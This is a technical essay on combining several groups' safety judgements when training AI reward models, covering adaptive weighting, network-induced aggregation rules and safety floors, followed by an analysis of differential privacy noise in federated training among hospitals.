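In the December 2025 evaluation by Srewa and colleagues, countries scored the server's answers to Pew's global survey questions. Srewa and colleagues compared four ways of combining the scores: average, minimum, maximum and adaptive weights. The server used the combined score to train Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

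The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that the policy has served badly so far. If $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for a response and $h_g$ its past average, the combined reward for $N$ groups is

$$R=\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big),\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k}e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}.$$

A group whose past average is 0.2 lower than another's gets $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the other's weight. The server weights groups this way only when a fairness index is below 0.9, and otherwise takes the plain average. The index is the average over questions of $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores on a question divided by their mean.

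In one task the policy ranked a question's answer options by how popular they would be. It earned points for each option in exactly the right place, with more for the top places. These were the results when the server also trained on that score:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
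| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average and the most even scores across groups, but plain averaging gave the worst group a slightly higher score. The minimum rule, which is meant to help the worst group, gave it the lowest score. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did better than plain averaging for the worst group, with a score of 0.61, but that number matches the average in their own table.

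The other task was to predict the share of people who would choose each option. All four rules did almost equally well on this task, and the adaptive rule probably never took effect. When the groups scored predictions by cosine similarity, the starting model's fairness index was already 0.97, above the threshold at which the server switches to plain averaging. The adaptive and average rules accordingly had the same results on nearly every measure.

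The fairness index is also a poor guide to safety, because it is high when a model serves every group equally badly. In the prediction task, the starting model put all the options in the right order only 23% of the time, but its fairness index on that measure was 0.97.

*APPA*, a follow-up by the same team, raised the threshold to 0.99 and replaced the past average with a moving average. It also added two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and a survey of American demographic groups. Its main claim is that adaptive weights improve the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. That matches Gemma's result on the global survey's ranking task, where the worst group scored 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with adaptive weights. But the worst-group score was 0.434 before any training, so adaptive weights raised it by only about 6%, and averaging lowered it. On the American survey,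 the minimum rule did better than adaptive weights for the worst group with two of the three models, but by less than 0.01.

Both studies test the policy against opinions predicted by the same model that supplied the rewards, so a policy that reproduced the predictor's mistakes would still score well. The survey questions also have little to do with harm. For example, one asks whether Germany has too much influence in the EU. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may make agreement between groups relatively easy.

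The adaptive rule has a more basic problem for safety, because a low past average doesn't show that a group is right about harm. Suppose the emergency department's past average is 0.5 and the other two groups' is 0.7. The rule then gives the emergency department 79% of the weight and picks X, despite the clinic's score of 0.1. The emergency department could also get this extra weight by scoring everything 0.2 lower than it really thinks. Adaptive weights seem better suited to opinions and style, where groups can reasonably take turns getting their way.

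### When organisations learn from one another's models

An aggregation rule can also arise without a server. For example, each hospital might tune its own assistant but keep it close to the others, perhaps by training it partly on their outputs. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) works out which rule results when models repeatedly update towards one another in this way.

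Each agent $v$ has a policy $q_v$ over the possible responses to one prompt and a fixed reward $r_v$. In every round it raises its expected reward, minus a penalty $\beta_v$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy is from a reference. The reference is a weighted geometric mean of the policies the agent observes, where $a_{vu}$ is the share of attention that $v$ pays to $u$. The best new policy is

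$$q_{v,t+1}(y)\propto e^{r_v(y)/\beta_v}\prod_u q_{u,t}(y)^{a_{vu}}.$$

In logarithms, each agent averages the others' policies and adds its own reward divided by $\beta_v$. Let $\pi_v$ be agent $v$'s share of the network's long-run attention, which is high if widely observed agents observe it. The averaging step leaves the $\pi$-weighted average of the log-policies unchanged, so only the rewards accumulate. Every agent ends up choosing the response with the highest value of

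$$\sum_v \frac{\pi_v}{\beta_v}\,r_v(y).$$

The network therefore takes a weighted sum of rewards, and an agent gets more weight if others give it more attention or if it optimises more aggressively (with a smaller $\beta_v$). With equal weights and the scores from the first example, the agents would settle on Z. If the emergency department halved its $\beta$, they would settle on X. Doubling its rewards would have the same effect, and nobody else could easily detect the change because only the department sees its own reward model.

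Vojnović proves this under several assumptions. Every agent must eventually influence every other, keep updating, and find the exact optimum separately for each prompt. The rewards must stay fixed, every response must start with nonzero probability, and one response must have the highest weighted sum. If an agent that the others follow never updates, its original policy permanently affects their final policies, and every response, including the harmful ones, keeps some probability.

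The result also changes if agents judge a response by how often it beats the others' current responses. However strong a preference is, it then counts for no more than a guaranteed win. In Vojnović's example, one agent with a quarter of the influence prefers the first response by 6 points, while two agents who share the rest prefer the second by 1 point. The weighted sum favours the first response, by 1.5 to 0.75. When only win rates above one half count, the one agent contributes at most $0.25\times0.5=0.125$ and the other two contribute $0.75\times0.23=0.17$, so the second response wins. The general guarantee for this version is weaker because it covers only the collective policy averaged over many rounds. That averaged policy wins at least half the time against any alternative, up to an error that Vojnović bounds.

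Influence can be very uneven in such a network. If many organisations each give one central model twice as much weight as the model gives all of them combined, the model has two thirds of the total influence, however many organisations there are. An error in its reward model would affect all of them.

Vojnović tested the weighted-sum rule on three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality that people had rated. Weighted and unweighted sums disagreed on 220 of 400 prompts in one set-up and 234 of 400 in another. After 25 rounds, the collective policy favoured the response the weighted sum predicted on 94% and 93% of those prompts, respectively. The test covered only the choice between two given responses, but it suggests that the rule can hold when training doesn't reach the exact optimum.

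As Vojnović notes, existing federated methods for human feedback don't follow these dynamics, because they combine updates or rewards by an explicit formula. The result is more relevant to companies that train on the outputs of each other's models. Those companies might end up with a common standard of harm that none of them chose.

### Should safety be a floor or an average?

Under all the rules above that add up scores, enough approval from some groups can outweigh a serious objection from another. This is usually acceptable for helpfulness, but for safety there is a good case for a floor that rules out any response that a group scores below a set limit, however much the others like it. The remaining responses can then be ranked by mean score.

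One argument for a floor is that harms often fall on people other than those who benefit. A faster answer for a hundred doctors doesn't compensate a suicidal patient who learns the lethal dose. Another argument is that the objecting group may know something the others don't. The psychiatric clinic sees most of the suicidal patients, so its 0.1 for X may be better evidence than two scores of 0.9 from wards that rarely see them, but averaging gives all three scores equal weight.

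One objection to a floor is that it gives every group a veto. Suppose each hospital wrongly objects to 2% of harmless responses, independently of the others. With 5 hospitals, the floor blocks 9.6% of harmless responses, and with 50 it blocks 64%. Blocking can also be unsafe, since a doctor treating an overdose may need the number. With a limit of 0.65, the floor blocks all three responses in the example, so whoever chose the fallback answer has in effect decided the outcome.

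A floor also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. With a limit of 0.15, the clinic's score rules out X, and Z has a higher mean than Y. The emergency department's true scores are 0.2 for Z and 0.6 for Y, but if it reports 0.1 for Z, it blocks Z and gets Y. The same false score also helps the department under plain averaging, where it lowers Z's mean to 0.617 and makes X win. But with scores between 0 and 1, one group out of a hundred can change an average by at most 0.01, whereas under a floor it can block a response alone. Medians are harder to move by exaggeration, which also helps against faulty or hostile clients, but in the example the clinic's low score for X has no effect on the median.

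Choosing one group at random and following its ranking would remove the incentive to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that a single set of model parameters can match the expected impact of such a lottery. In the example, however, the lottery would pick X two times out of three, which would hardly be acceptable to a group that considers X dangerous.

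If blocking a response required objections from two hospitals, far fewer harmless responses would be blocked. With five hospitals and the same 2% error rate, the share falls from 9.6% to about 0.4%. But this rule would also miss any harm that only the psychiatric clinic recognises. A better rule would let a single objection block a response provisionally, and require the objecting hospital to name a category of harm from an agreed list and justify the objection to reviewers from other hospitals. The reviewers could use invented cases that raise the same issue, so that no patient records leave the hospital. Review takes staff time, so this rule is practical only for a narrow set of severe harms.

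I think a narrow floor is the best choice for hospitals, with averaging for everything above it. Hospitals are few enough to review each other's objections, and they could damage their reputations by exaggerating. The case for a floor is much weaker with millions of anonymous users, because almost anything will draw an objection from some of them.

### Unpopular but legitimate views

A shared reward model can also suppress answers that are unpopular but not harmful. The forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, presented as rough and unresearched notes, considers a scheme in which all users' feedback continually adjusts some of a model's weights. It raises the concern that the model would come to treat whatever most people believe as true and discourage everyone else from thinking otherwise. A vegetarian, for instance, should be able to reason with the model from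 the premise that eating meat is wrong, even if 90% of people disagree.

Theory partly supports this worry. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition, and they cite the classic criticism that this rewards blandness. For example, an addiction service may consider advice on injecting drugs more safely essential, while most other hospitals prefer an answer that simply tells the user to stop. Averaging would favour the answer that tells the user to stop, and a floor could block the safer-injection advice altogether if a single hospital disapproved.

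The post suggests penalising the model for a contested view only when it fails to mention that the view is contested or to acknowledge the other side. This could work for political and moral opinions, though the author admits that constant reminders would be annoying. The approach doesn't settle whether an assistant should give the injection advice.

The hospitals need to ask their staff whether a response is likely to injure someone, and how, rather than whether it is acceptable. Staff who are asked about acceptability may mark down anything they disapprove of, but it is harder to pass off disapproval as a safety objection when they have to explain how the injury would happen. The hospitals could also look for responses that the shared reward model rates as harmful but one specialist service strongly supports, and have people review them before the model blocks anything.

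## Adding differential privacy: how noise slows the training

Under any aggregation rule, the updates and scores that hospitals send can reveal information about patients unless the hospitals add the noise that differential privacy requires. How much this noise harms training depends mostly on how many contributors share it, so a method that works for a million phones can fail completely for five hospitals.

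### One private round

Suppose first that the guarantee has to cover everything one client contributes. A round of private FedAvg then works as follows:

1. The server includes each client with probability $q$, independently of the others, and keeps the selection secret.
2. Each selected client trains the model on its own data and computes its update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
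3. If the update is longer than a limit $C$, the client clips it, scaling it down to length $C$.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates.
5. The server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every weight in the sum. The constant $z$ is the noise multiplier.
6. The server divides the result by $n$, the expected number of selected clients, and adds it to the model.

A program called a privacy accountant then calculates the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole training run from $q$, $z$ and the number of rounds.

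One client can change the sum in step 4 by at most $C$, and the noise is $z$ times that size, so $C$ affects accuracy but not privacy. A large $C$ adds more noise, while a small one distorts the average. Suppose three clients want to change a weight by 0.5, 0.5 and −3. The true average is −0.67. With $C=1$ the average becomes 0, and with $C=0.5$ it becomes +0.17, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

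Private FedAvg also gives every client the same weight. If the largest hospital kept its 40% share, it could change the average more than the others, and the noise would have to be large enough to hide its larger effect. With equal weights, the psychiatric clinic's share rises from 2% to 20%.

### How much the noise hurts

With $C=1$, $z=1$ and an adapter with a million weights, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each weight and a total length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000$. Averaging over $n$ clients reduces that length to $1{,}000/n$, which is 100 for ten clients and 1 for a thousand. The averaged update is never longer than 1, and usually shorter because the clients' updates partly cancel.

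This comparison makes the noise look worse than it is, because the noise spreads over a million directions. Along any one direction its standard deviation is only $1/n$, or 0.1 for ten clients, while an update that all the clients agree on can have length 1. What matters is how many directions affect the loss. Near a minimum, one round of noise raises the expected loss by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{zC}{n}\right)^2\sum_i h_i,$$

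where $h_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$. If 100 directions have curvature 1 and the rest are flat, ten clients' noise raises the loss by 0.5, which is most of the 0.69 that separates an untrained reward model from a perfect one. With a thousand clients the rise is 0.00005. But if all million directions had curvature 1, even a thousand clients' noise would raise the loss by 0.5.

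The effect of the noise also depends on the number of rounds. Later updates pull the model back in directions where the loss is curved, so the noise stays bounded there, but in flat directions it accumulates uncorrected and its length grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds with ten clients, that length is about 1,000, and a neural network's flat directions are unlikely to stay flat over such a distance.

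Training fewer weights reduces the total noise. A linear final layer with 4,096 weights has noise of length $64/n$ instead of $1{,}000/n$. With adapters, adding noise to both factors of the product $BA$ also creates a term in which the two noises are multiplied together. Fixing $A$ removes this term, in addition to making the average exact.

### Adding up the privacy loss over all rounds

Each round reveals a little more about the clients. If every client takes part in every round, the noise multiplier $z$ has to grow with the square root of the number of rounds to keep the same privacy guarantee. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, one round at $z=1$ gives $\varepsilon=4.4$, and 100 rounds give about 92, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Keeping 100 rounds within $\varepsilon=8$ takes a $z$ of about 6, and keeping them within $\varepsilon=1$ takes about 37. For five hospitals with a million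 adapter weights, the noise in the average would have length 1,200 at $\varepsilon=8$ and about 7,500 at $\varepsilon=1$, while the update has length at most 1.

Phones get a much better tradeoff between privacy and noise because most of them do not take part in a given round, and nobody outside the server knows which ones did. Suppose the server picks about 1,000 out of a million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, with $z=1$. Standard accounting gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 1.1 at $\delta=10^{-7}$, and the noise in each average has length 1.

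Secret sampling also reduces how much noise must be added for extra rounds. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained on about 7,000 problems and drew about 128 of them per round. For $\varepsilon=8$, they needed a noise multiplier of 0.484 for 50 rounds and 0.520 for 100. Doubling the rounds therefore raised the noise by 7%, whereas it would have risen by 41% if every round had used all the problems.

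Five hospitals are too few to get this benefit from a large number of clients, so they have a reason to take more local steps and use fewer rounds. In the earlier two-client example, training took 16 rounds with one local step per round and 3 rounds with ten. At $\varepsilon=8$, this reduction in rounds would cut the required $z$ from 2.4 to about 1.04. However, the longer local training makes client B's first update about 2.5 times as long. If $C$ rises to match, the noise per round is about the same as before. The clients still benefit from having fewer noisy rounds, but client drift increases.

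The privacy accounting must also include everything else the clients release. If hospitals train at $\varepsilon=8$, dislike the result and train again on the same records, the simplest accounting gives $\varepsilon=16$ for the two runs. The accuracy counts they send back during training also add to the privacy loss. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their $\varepsilon$ covers only the reported run and not the pilot runs they used to choose its settings, which they say is common practice in private fine-tuning.

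### Who adds the noise

In the procedure above, the server adds the noise after it receives the clients' updates. The clients therefore have to trust it to add the noise and to keep their individual updates secret. The differential privacy guarantee protects them only from people who see the resulting models.

Clients who don't trust the server can each add the full noise to their own update. The noise partly cancels when the server averages the updates from $n$ clients, but its length only falls from $1{,}000$ to $1{,}000/\sqrt n$, so it takes a million clients to bring it down to 1.

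Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise. Each of the $n$ clients adds noise with standard deviation $zC/\sqrt n$ to its update, and the cryptography reveals only the sum of the noisy updates to the server. The noise variances add up to $z^2C^2$, the same as a trusted server would have added. The clients also have to round their updates, because these protocols add whole numbers.

| Who adds the noise | Length with 10 clients | Length with 1,000 clients | Whom a client must trust |
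|---|---|---|---|
| The server | 100 | 1 | The server |
| Each client, in full | 316 | 32 | Only its own software |
| Each client, a share under secure aggregation | 100 | 1 | The cryptography, and enough of the other clients |

Under secure aggregation, each client's privacy also depends on the other clients, because each knows its own share of the noise. If four of five hospitals told the server their updates and their noise, the server could subtract both, leaving the fifth hospital protected only by its own share, which is 45% of the intended noise. A guarantee of $\varepsilon=8$ over 100 rounds would then weaken to about 22. Clients that drop out or skip the noise also weaken the guarantee, but less severely. Each client can compensate by adding more than its share, if the hospitals agree beforehand on how many failures to allow for.

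A fourth option is to add the noise inside protected hardware, as Google's newest system does. The clients then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the server's operator.

### Protecting patients instead of hospitals

Hospitals mainly need to protect their patients, and there are far more patients than hospitals. If the privacy guarantee covers each patient, each hospital includes each of its patients in a round with probability, say, 10%. It computes one gradient for each selected patient, clips that gradient to length at most $C$, and sums the results. It then adds its share of the noise and sends the total under secure aggregation. The server divides by the expected number of selected patients across all hospitals.

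If the hospitals' 10,000 pairs come from 10,000 different patients, about 1,000 patients take part in each round. With $z=1$ and a million weights, the noise has length 1. Over 100 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is at most 8 at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Hiding whole hospitals at the same privacy level, also over 100 rounds, produced noise of length 1,200.

This design allows only one gradient step per round, so it needs many rounds but has no client drift. The privacy guarantee doesn't hide facts about the hospital as a whole, such as how many overdoses it treats or how strictly its staff judge answers. A hospital that considers those facts confidential should probably not join a federation of five.

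The guarantee also depends on each patient counting as one unit. Zhao and colleagues warn that the unit in their own method is "a prompt, not a person". For someone with $k$ records, the guarantee weakens to

$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\right).$$

As one person contributes more conversations, $\delta$ grows faster than $\varepsilon$. If the guarantee for a single conversation is $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, a patient with five conversations gets $\varepsilon=5$ and $\delta=0.0027$. With ten conversations, $\delta$ reaches 0.81, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. At the $\varepsilon=8$ that Zhao and colleagues used, the formula guarantees nothing once a person contributes three prompts. More careful accounting gives smaller values, but the protection still gets much weaker.

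Hospitals can avoid the problem by combining all of a patient's conversations into one gradient before clipping it. Zhao and colleagues did the same for prompts. Their model wrote eight responses to every prompt, so clipping each response's gradient separately would have let one prompt change the sum by up to $8C$. They clipped the combined gradient once, which kept the limit at $C$.

A patient who has been to two of the hospitals can still contribute $2C$, since neither hospital knows about the other's records. The hospitals would have to match their patient lists privately or add twice as much noise.

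### Flipping labels at random

When the conversations themselves are not sensitive, the hospitals can protect just the labels. This would suit a common set of invented conversations that nurses at every hospital judge. The standard method is randomised response, which survey researchers developed in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. Each nurse's software reports her true label with probability

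$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

and the opposite label otherwise. A reported label is then at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one true label as under the other, which is exactly what differential privacy requires, with $\delta=0$. Nobody else has to be trusted, because the true label never leaves the nurse's computer.

At $\varepsilon=1$ the software flips 27% of labels. Suppose a share $s$ of nurses think answer A is safer, and let $f$ be the probability of a flip. The expected share of reported labels for A is

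$$s' = f+(1-2f)s.$$

The server knows $f$, so it can solve for $s$. But dividing by $1-2f$ magnifies the random error, and the variance grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2f)^2}=\left(\frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\right)^2.$$

To reach the same precision, the hospitals need more labels by this factor, which is 4.7 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 17 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. For example, 10,000 private labels give the same precision as about 2,100 ordinary ones at $\varepsilon=1$ and 600 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The psychiatric clinic's 200 labels would be equivalent to 43 ordinary ones at $\varepsilon=1$ and 12 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

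These factors apply when nurses are evenly split. When they mostly agree, the factors are larger, because labels without privacy noise would have little random error. If 95% consider A safer, estimating that share equally well at $\varepsilon=1$ takes about 20 times as many labels as it would without the noise. Finding out which answer the majority prefers takes far fewer labels.

Flipped labels also shrink the reward model's margins. If nurses unanimously prefer A, the reported labels favour it by $e^\varepsilon$ to 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, a model trained on enough reported labels would give a correct dose and a fatal one scores that differ by only 1. Developers can correct this by replacing $\sigma(m)$ in the loss with $f+(1-2f)\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin and $f$ is the probability that a label is flipped.

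Theory gives a similar picture of the cost. Wu, Thareja and colleagues, in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, studied policies trained on private labels with a penalty for straying from the starting policy. They proved that the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(e^\varepsilon-1)^2\,n},$$

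up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better. For small $\varepsilon$ this rate and the randomised response factor both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires about four times as many labels. They already differ between $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, where the rate grows sevenfold and the exact factor only 3.6-fold. At large $\varepsilon$ the rate falls towards zero, which would make private labels better than ordinary ones, so it can only describe strong privacy.

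The software should apply the random flip to each label once and keep the result. If it flipped the label afresh in every round, the server could average the reports and recover the true label. With a fixed flip, the hospitals can train for any number of rounds without weakening the privacy guarantee. A nurse who judges a hundred pairs still reveals more than one who judges a single pair, since her total $\varepsilon$ can be a hundred times as high.

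### What private training has achieved so far

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a safety judge. Cho and Sun protected whole records, text as well as labels, and used the entire privacy budget on the reward model. Anyone can then use that model to rank answers or train policies without further privacy loss, as long as they don't go back to the private data. This is a good argument for a shared private judge, because one training run can serve many assistants.

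Other researchers have made the policy private as well. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, divided the data into three parts and trained the initial policy, the reward model and the final policy on one part each. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, compared several private optimisers for DPO and reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues had no reward model to protect, because a program checked their model's answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. These are the main results:

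| Work | What counts as one unit | Model | Private result | Result without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | One record | Gemma-2B with a linear reward layer | 58.93% of pairs correct at ε=0.5, 59.44% at 1, 59.69% at 2 | – |
| Wu, Inan and colleagues | One example | GPT-2 Large, writing summaries | Reward of 0.40 at ε=1, 1.14 at 2, 1.06 at 4, 0.93 at 8 | 1.49 |
| Chen and colleagues | One example | Llama-8B, trained with DPO | Reward of 1.49 at ε=1, 1.88 at 3 | 1.87 |
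| Zhao and colleagues | One prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gain at ε=8 of 85% to 90% of the non-private gain on mathematics, 45% on common sense | 100% |

Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, which is only partly about safety, and tested on 8,000 others. Their accuracy of 59% is low for a reward model, but noise is probably not the main reason, because raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 2 added less than a percentage point. Cho and Sun attribute the low accuracy to freezing the language model and training only a linear layer on top of it. Training the same layer without noise would show how much the privacy protection lowered accuracy, but their main comparison doesn't include such a run.

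They report that private DPO and private reinforcement learning scored only 52% to 53% on the same pairs. The comparison is not like for like, because they scored those methods by how often the policy gave the preferred response a higher total probability, and total probability tends to favour short responses whatever their quality.

Their simulations compare the methods more fairly. With 1,000 pairs, $\varepsilon=1$ and a strong penalty for straying from the starting policy, the policy based on a private reward model fell 43% short of the possible improvement, while private DPO produced a policy much worse than the starting one. The two methods did equally well on 1,000 pairs when the penalty was weaker, and private DPO did better on 100 pairs when it was weaker still.

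Cho and Sun also prove that the policy's shortfall is at most of the order

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2},$$

for a linear reward layer with $d$ weights and $n$ pairs. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it is smaller than the first once $n$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ that would take only four pairs, which is too good to be true. The bound treats as a constant how much the training pairs vary in their least varied direction. When the features have limited length, this quantity has to shrink as $d$ grows, so the real cost rises faster with $d$ than the formula suggests. The theorem's own condition on sample size works out to at least 170,000 pairs for Gemma-2B's 2,048 features, at 95% confidence. It therefore doesn't cover the experiment with 32,000.

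The older experiment by Wu, Inan and colleagues shows how unstable private policy training can be. At $\varepsilon=1$ the final policy scored 0.40, below the 0.51 it had before reinforcement learning. The score peaked at $\varepsilon=2$ and fell as privacy became weaker, which the paper attributes to too little tuning. Although the experiment used GPT-2, a very old model, the paper's explanation of why the reward model must be private even when policy training is private still holds. Secret sampling protects records that are absent from a round, but a non-private reward model brings information from all its training pairs into every round.

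The scores reported by Chen and colleagues are not a sound basis for choosing an $\varepsilon$, although they look much better and privacy doesn't seem to lower them from $\varepsilon=3$ onwards. Their model scored 1.60 at $\varepsilon=0$, where it can't learn anything from the data, but only 1.49 at $\varepsilon=1$. The scores come from 300 prompts and have no error bars. The paper also describes its privacy accounting in two incompatible ways, and its published algorithm clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, so averaging over a large batch no longer makes the noise smaller relative to what it has to hide.

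Zhao and colleagues were more careful and ran a control that was identical except that it did not use the rewards. The private model beat this control by 2.65 and 3.24 percentage points on the two mathematics tests. Increasing the noise to move from $\varepsilon=8$ to $\varepsilon=1$ lowered accuracy on the harder test by only about 0.6 points, but the model had little room to improve in mathematics. On common-sense questions, where it had more room, the privacy noise removed more than half of the possible gain. A safety judge that is initially poor at judging clinical harm may be closer to the common-sense case.

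All four works trained on data in one place. Cho and Sun leave federated training to future work, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists federated alignment and privacy among the open problems of distributed training. Most of what Cho and Sun found should still hold for the patient-level design, because with one gradient step per round and shared noise under secure aggregation, the hospitals compute the same noisy sums as a data centre that held all the records, apart from rounding. The hospitals have 10,000 pairs, fewer than a third of what Cho and Sun had, so the noise would matter more at the same $\varepsilon$. The results don't carry over to FedAvg with many local steps, where clipping and client drift can both bias the average.

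### When clients need different levels of privacy

A psychiatric clinic may need a smaller $\varepsilon$ than an orthopaedic hospital. If every site adopts the strictest level, the others add more noise than they need.

In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), each client chooses its own $\varepsilon$ and adds its own noise, so the server never sees an unprotected update. The privacy guarantee covers individual records, and a client that takes part more often has to add more noise each time. The server therefore picks clients with lenient privacy requirements more often, using a formula that balances the noise against the bias from uneven selection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with earlier ways of picking clients.

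The bias could be serious for a safety judge. In this system, if clients use all their records in every step, the noise is roughly proportional to $1/(n\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of records. A clinic with 200 records and $\varepsilon=0.5$ adds about 40 times as much noise as a hospital with 4,000 records and $\varepsilon=1$. A server that selected clients only for low noise would rarely pick the clinic, so training would leave out most of the cases about suicide. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure this kind of loss.

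Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a method that groups clients with similar privacy needs and protects each group at its own level. An extended version also drops unimportant weights, which would otherwise add only noise, and calculates how often each group should take part in training. The method seems better suited to large federations than to five hospitals, where a group with strict privacy needs might have only one member and so couldn't spread the noise across several.

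Under secure aggregation, a strict hospital has a simpler option, which is to clip its patients' gradients to $C/2$ while the other hospitals use $C$. The total noise stays the same, so the other hospitals don't have to add any, but it is twice as large relative to the most that one of the strict hospital's patients can contribute. The tighter clipping can also halve those patients' influence on the model, which is a serious drawback if they are the only ones with a particular kind of case.

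The choice of $\varepsilon$ can itself reveal private information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks for strict privacy because of an existing medical condition. A server that knows each client's $\varepsilon$ could guess who has such a condition. Hospitals should therefore set $\varepsilon$ by a public rule, such as one value for all psychiatric services, rather than by what their records contain.

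## Keeping rare safety signals from being lost in the noise

Privacy noise can destroy a reward model's ability to recognise a rare harm while its average loss hardly changes. If one pair in 200 is about a suicidal patient and noise shrinks the margin on those pairs from 2 to 0, the average loss rises by 0.003. Cho and Sun measured small changes in overall accuracy, which could easily hide such a failure.

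### How much one report can teach a private model

Pure client-level differential privacy, where δ is 0, limits how much one client's data can affect whether the trained model flags a particular harmful response. Training uses random noise and a random choice of clients, so there is some chance that the model will flag the response without that client's data. Adding the data can multiply this chance by at most $e^\varepsilon$. At ε=1, a 1% chance would rise to at most 2.7%, however clear the client's evidence is. If one report could reliably teach the model to flag the response, anyone could find out whether the report existed by testing the model.

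When $k$ clients report the same harm, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon=1$, two clients can raise the chance from 1% to at most 7.4%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five, the formula gives 148%, so it no longer limits the chance. The privacy guarantee therefore rules out reliable learning from one report but allows it from five, though training may still fail to achieve it.

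Most private training adds Gaussian noise, which sets a tighter limit. If every client takes part in every round, $k$ clients can raise a chance of $p$ to at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+k\mu\big),\qquad \mu=\frac{\sqrt T}{z},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $T$ the number of rounds and $z$ the noise multiplier. With δ=10⁻⁵, $\mu$ is 0.27 at ε=1 and 1.67 at ε=8. These are the limits for a response that the model would otherwise flag with a chance of 1%:

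| Clients that report the harm | Pure DP, ε=1 | Gaussian noise, ε=1 | Gaussian noise, ε=8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.7% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 16% | over 99% |
| 10 | over 99% | 64% | over 99% |

The clients would reach these limits only if, in every round, they sent updates as large as clipping allows, pointing exactly in the direction that determines whether the model flags this response. Similar limits apply to the number of patients if the privacy guarantee protects patients instead of whole clients.

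### How clipping and noise weaken a rare signal

Clipping limits the influence of cases the model has not yet learned, because badly misranked pairs have the largest gradients. In a linear reward layer without clipping, one suicide pair ranked wrongly by a margin of 3 can have as much influence as 20 dose pairs ranked correctly by the same margin. If the clipping limit is below the norm of every gradient, all pairs have equal influence, so the more numerous dose pairs outweigh the suicide pair.

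Methods that adjust the clipping limit automatically can make this worse. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn et al., 2025) gives a simple example in which 60% of the data points lie at 0 and 40% at 1. The task is to estimate the mean, which is 0.4. Each point's gradient moves the estimate towards that point, in proportion to the distance between them. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink. The algorithm lowers the limit to match, which also reduces the minority's influence, and the estimate ends up at 0.

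Setting a minimum for the limit prevents this collapse. On two image datasets, the minimum raised accuracy on the worst-performing class by more than 10 percentage points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a fixed limit. However, a higher limit also means more noise.

Noise drowns out a rare harm because few records support it. Suppose $k$ patients have met the harm and each takes part in a round with probability $q$. If their gradients all have the full length $C$ and point the same way, their total push over $T$ rounds averages $kqTC$. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $zC\sqrt T$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

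$$\frac{kq\sqrt T}{z}.$$

In the patient-level design for the five hospitals, with $q=0.1$, $T=100$ and $z=1$, the signal-to-noise ratio equals $k$. One patient's signal is no larger than typical noise, while the signal from 50 patients stands out clearly. In the earlier phone example, which samples 1,000 of a million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, the ratio is about $0.03k$. Ten phones produce a signal about a third as large as the noise, and a hundred produce one about three times as large. Real signals will be weaker than these figures suggest, because gradients differ in direction and shrink as the model learns.

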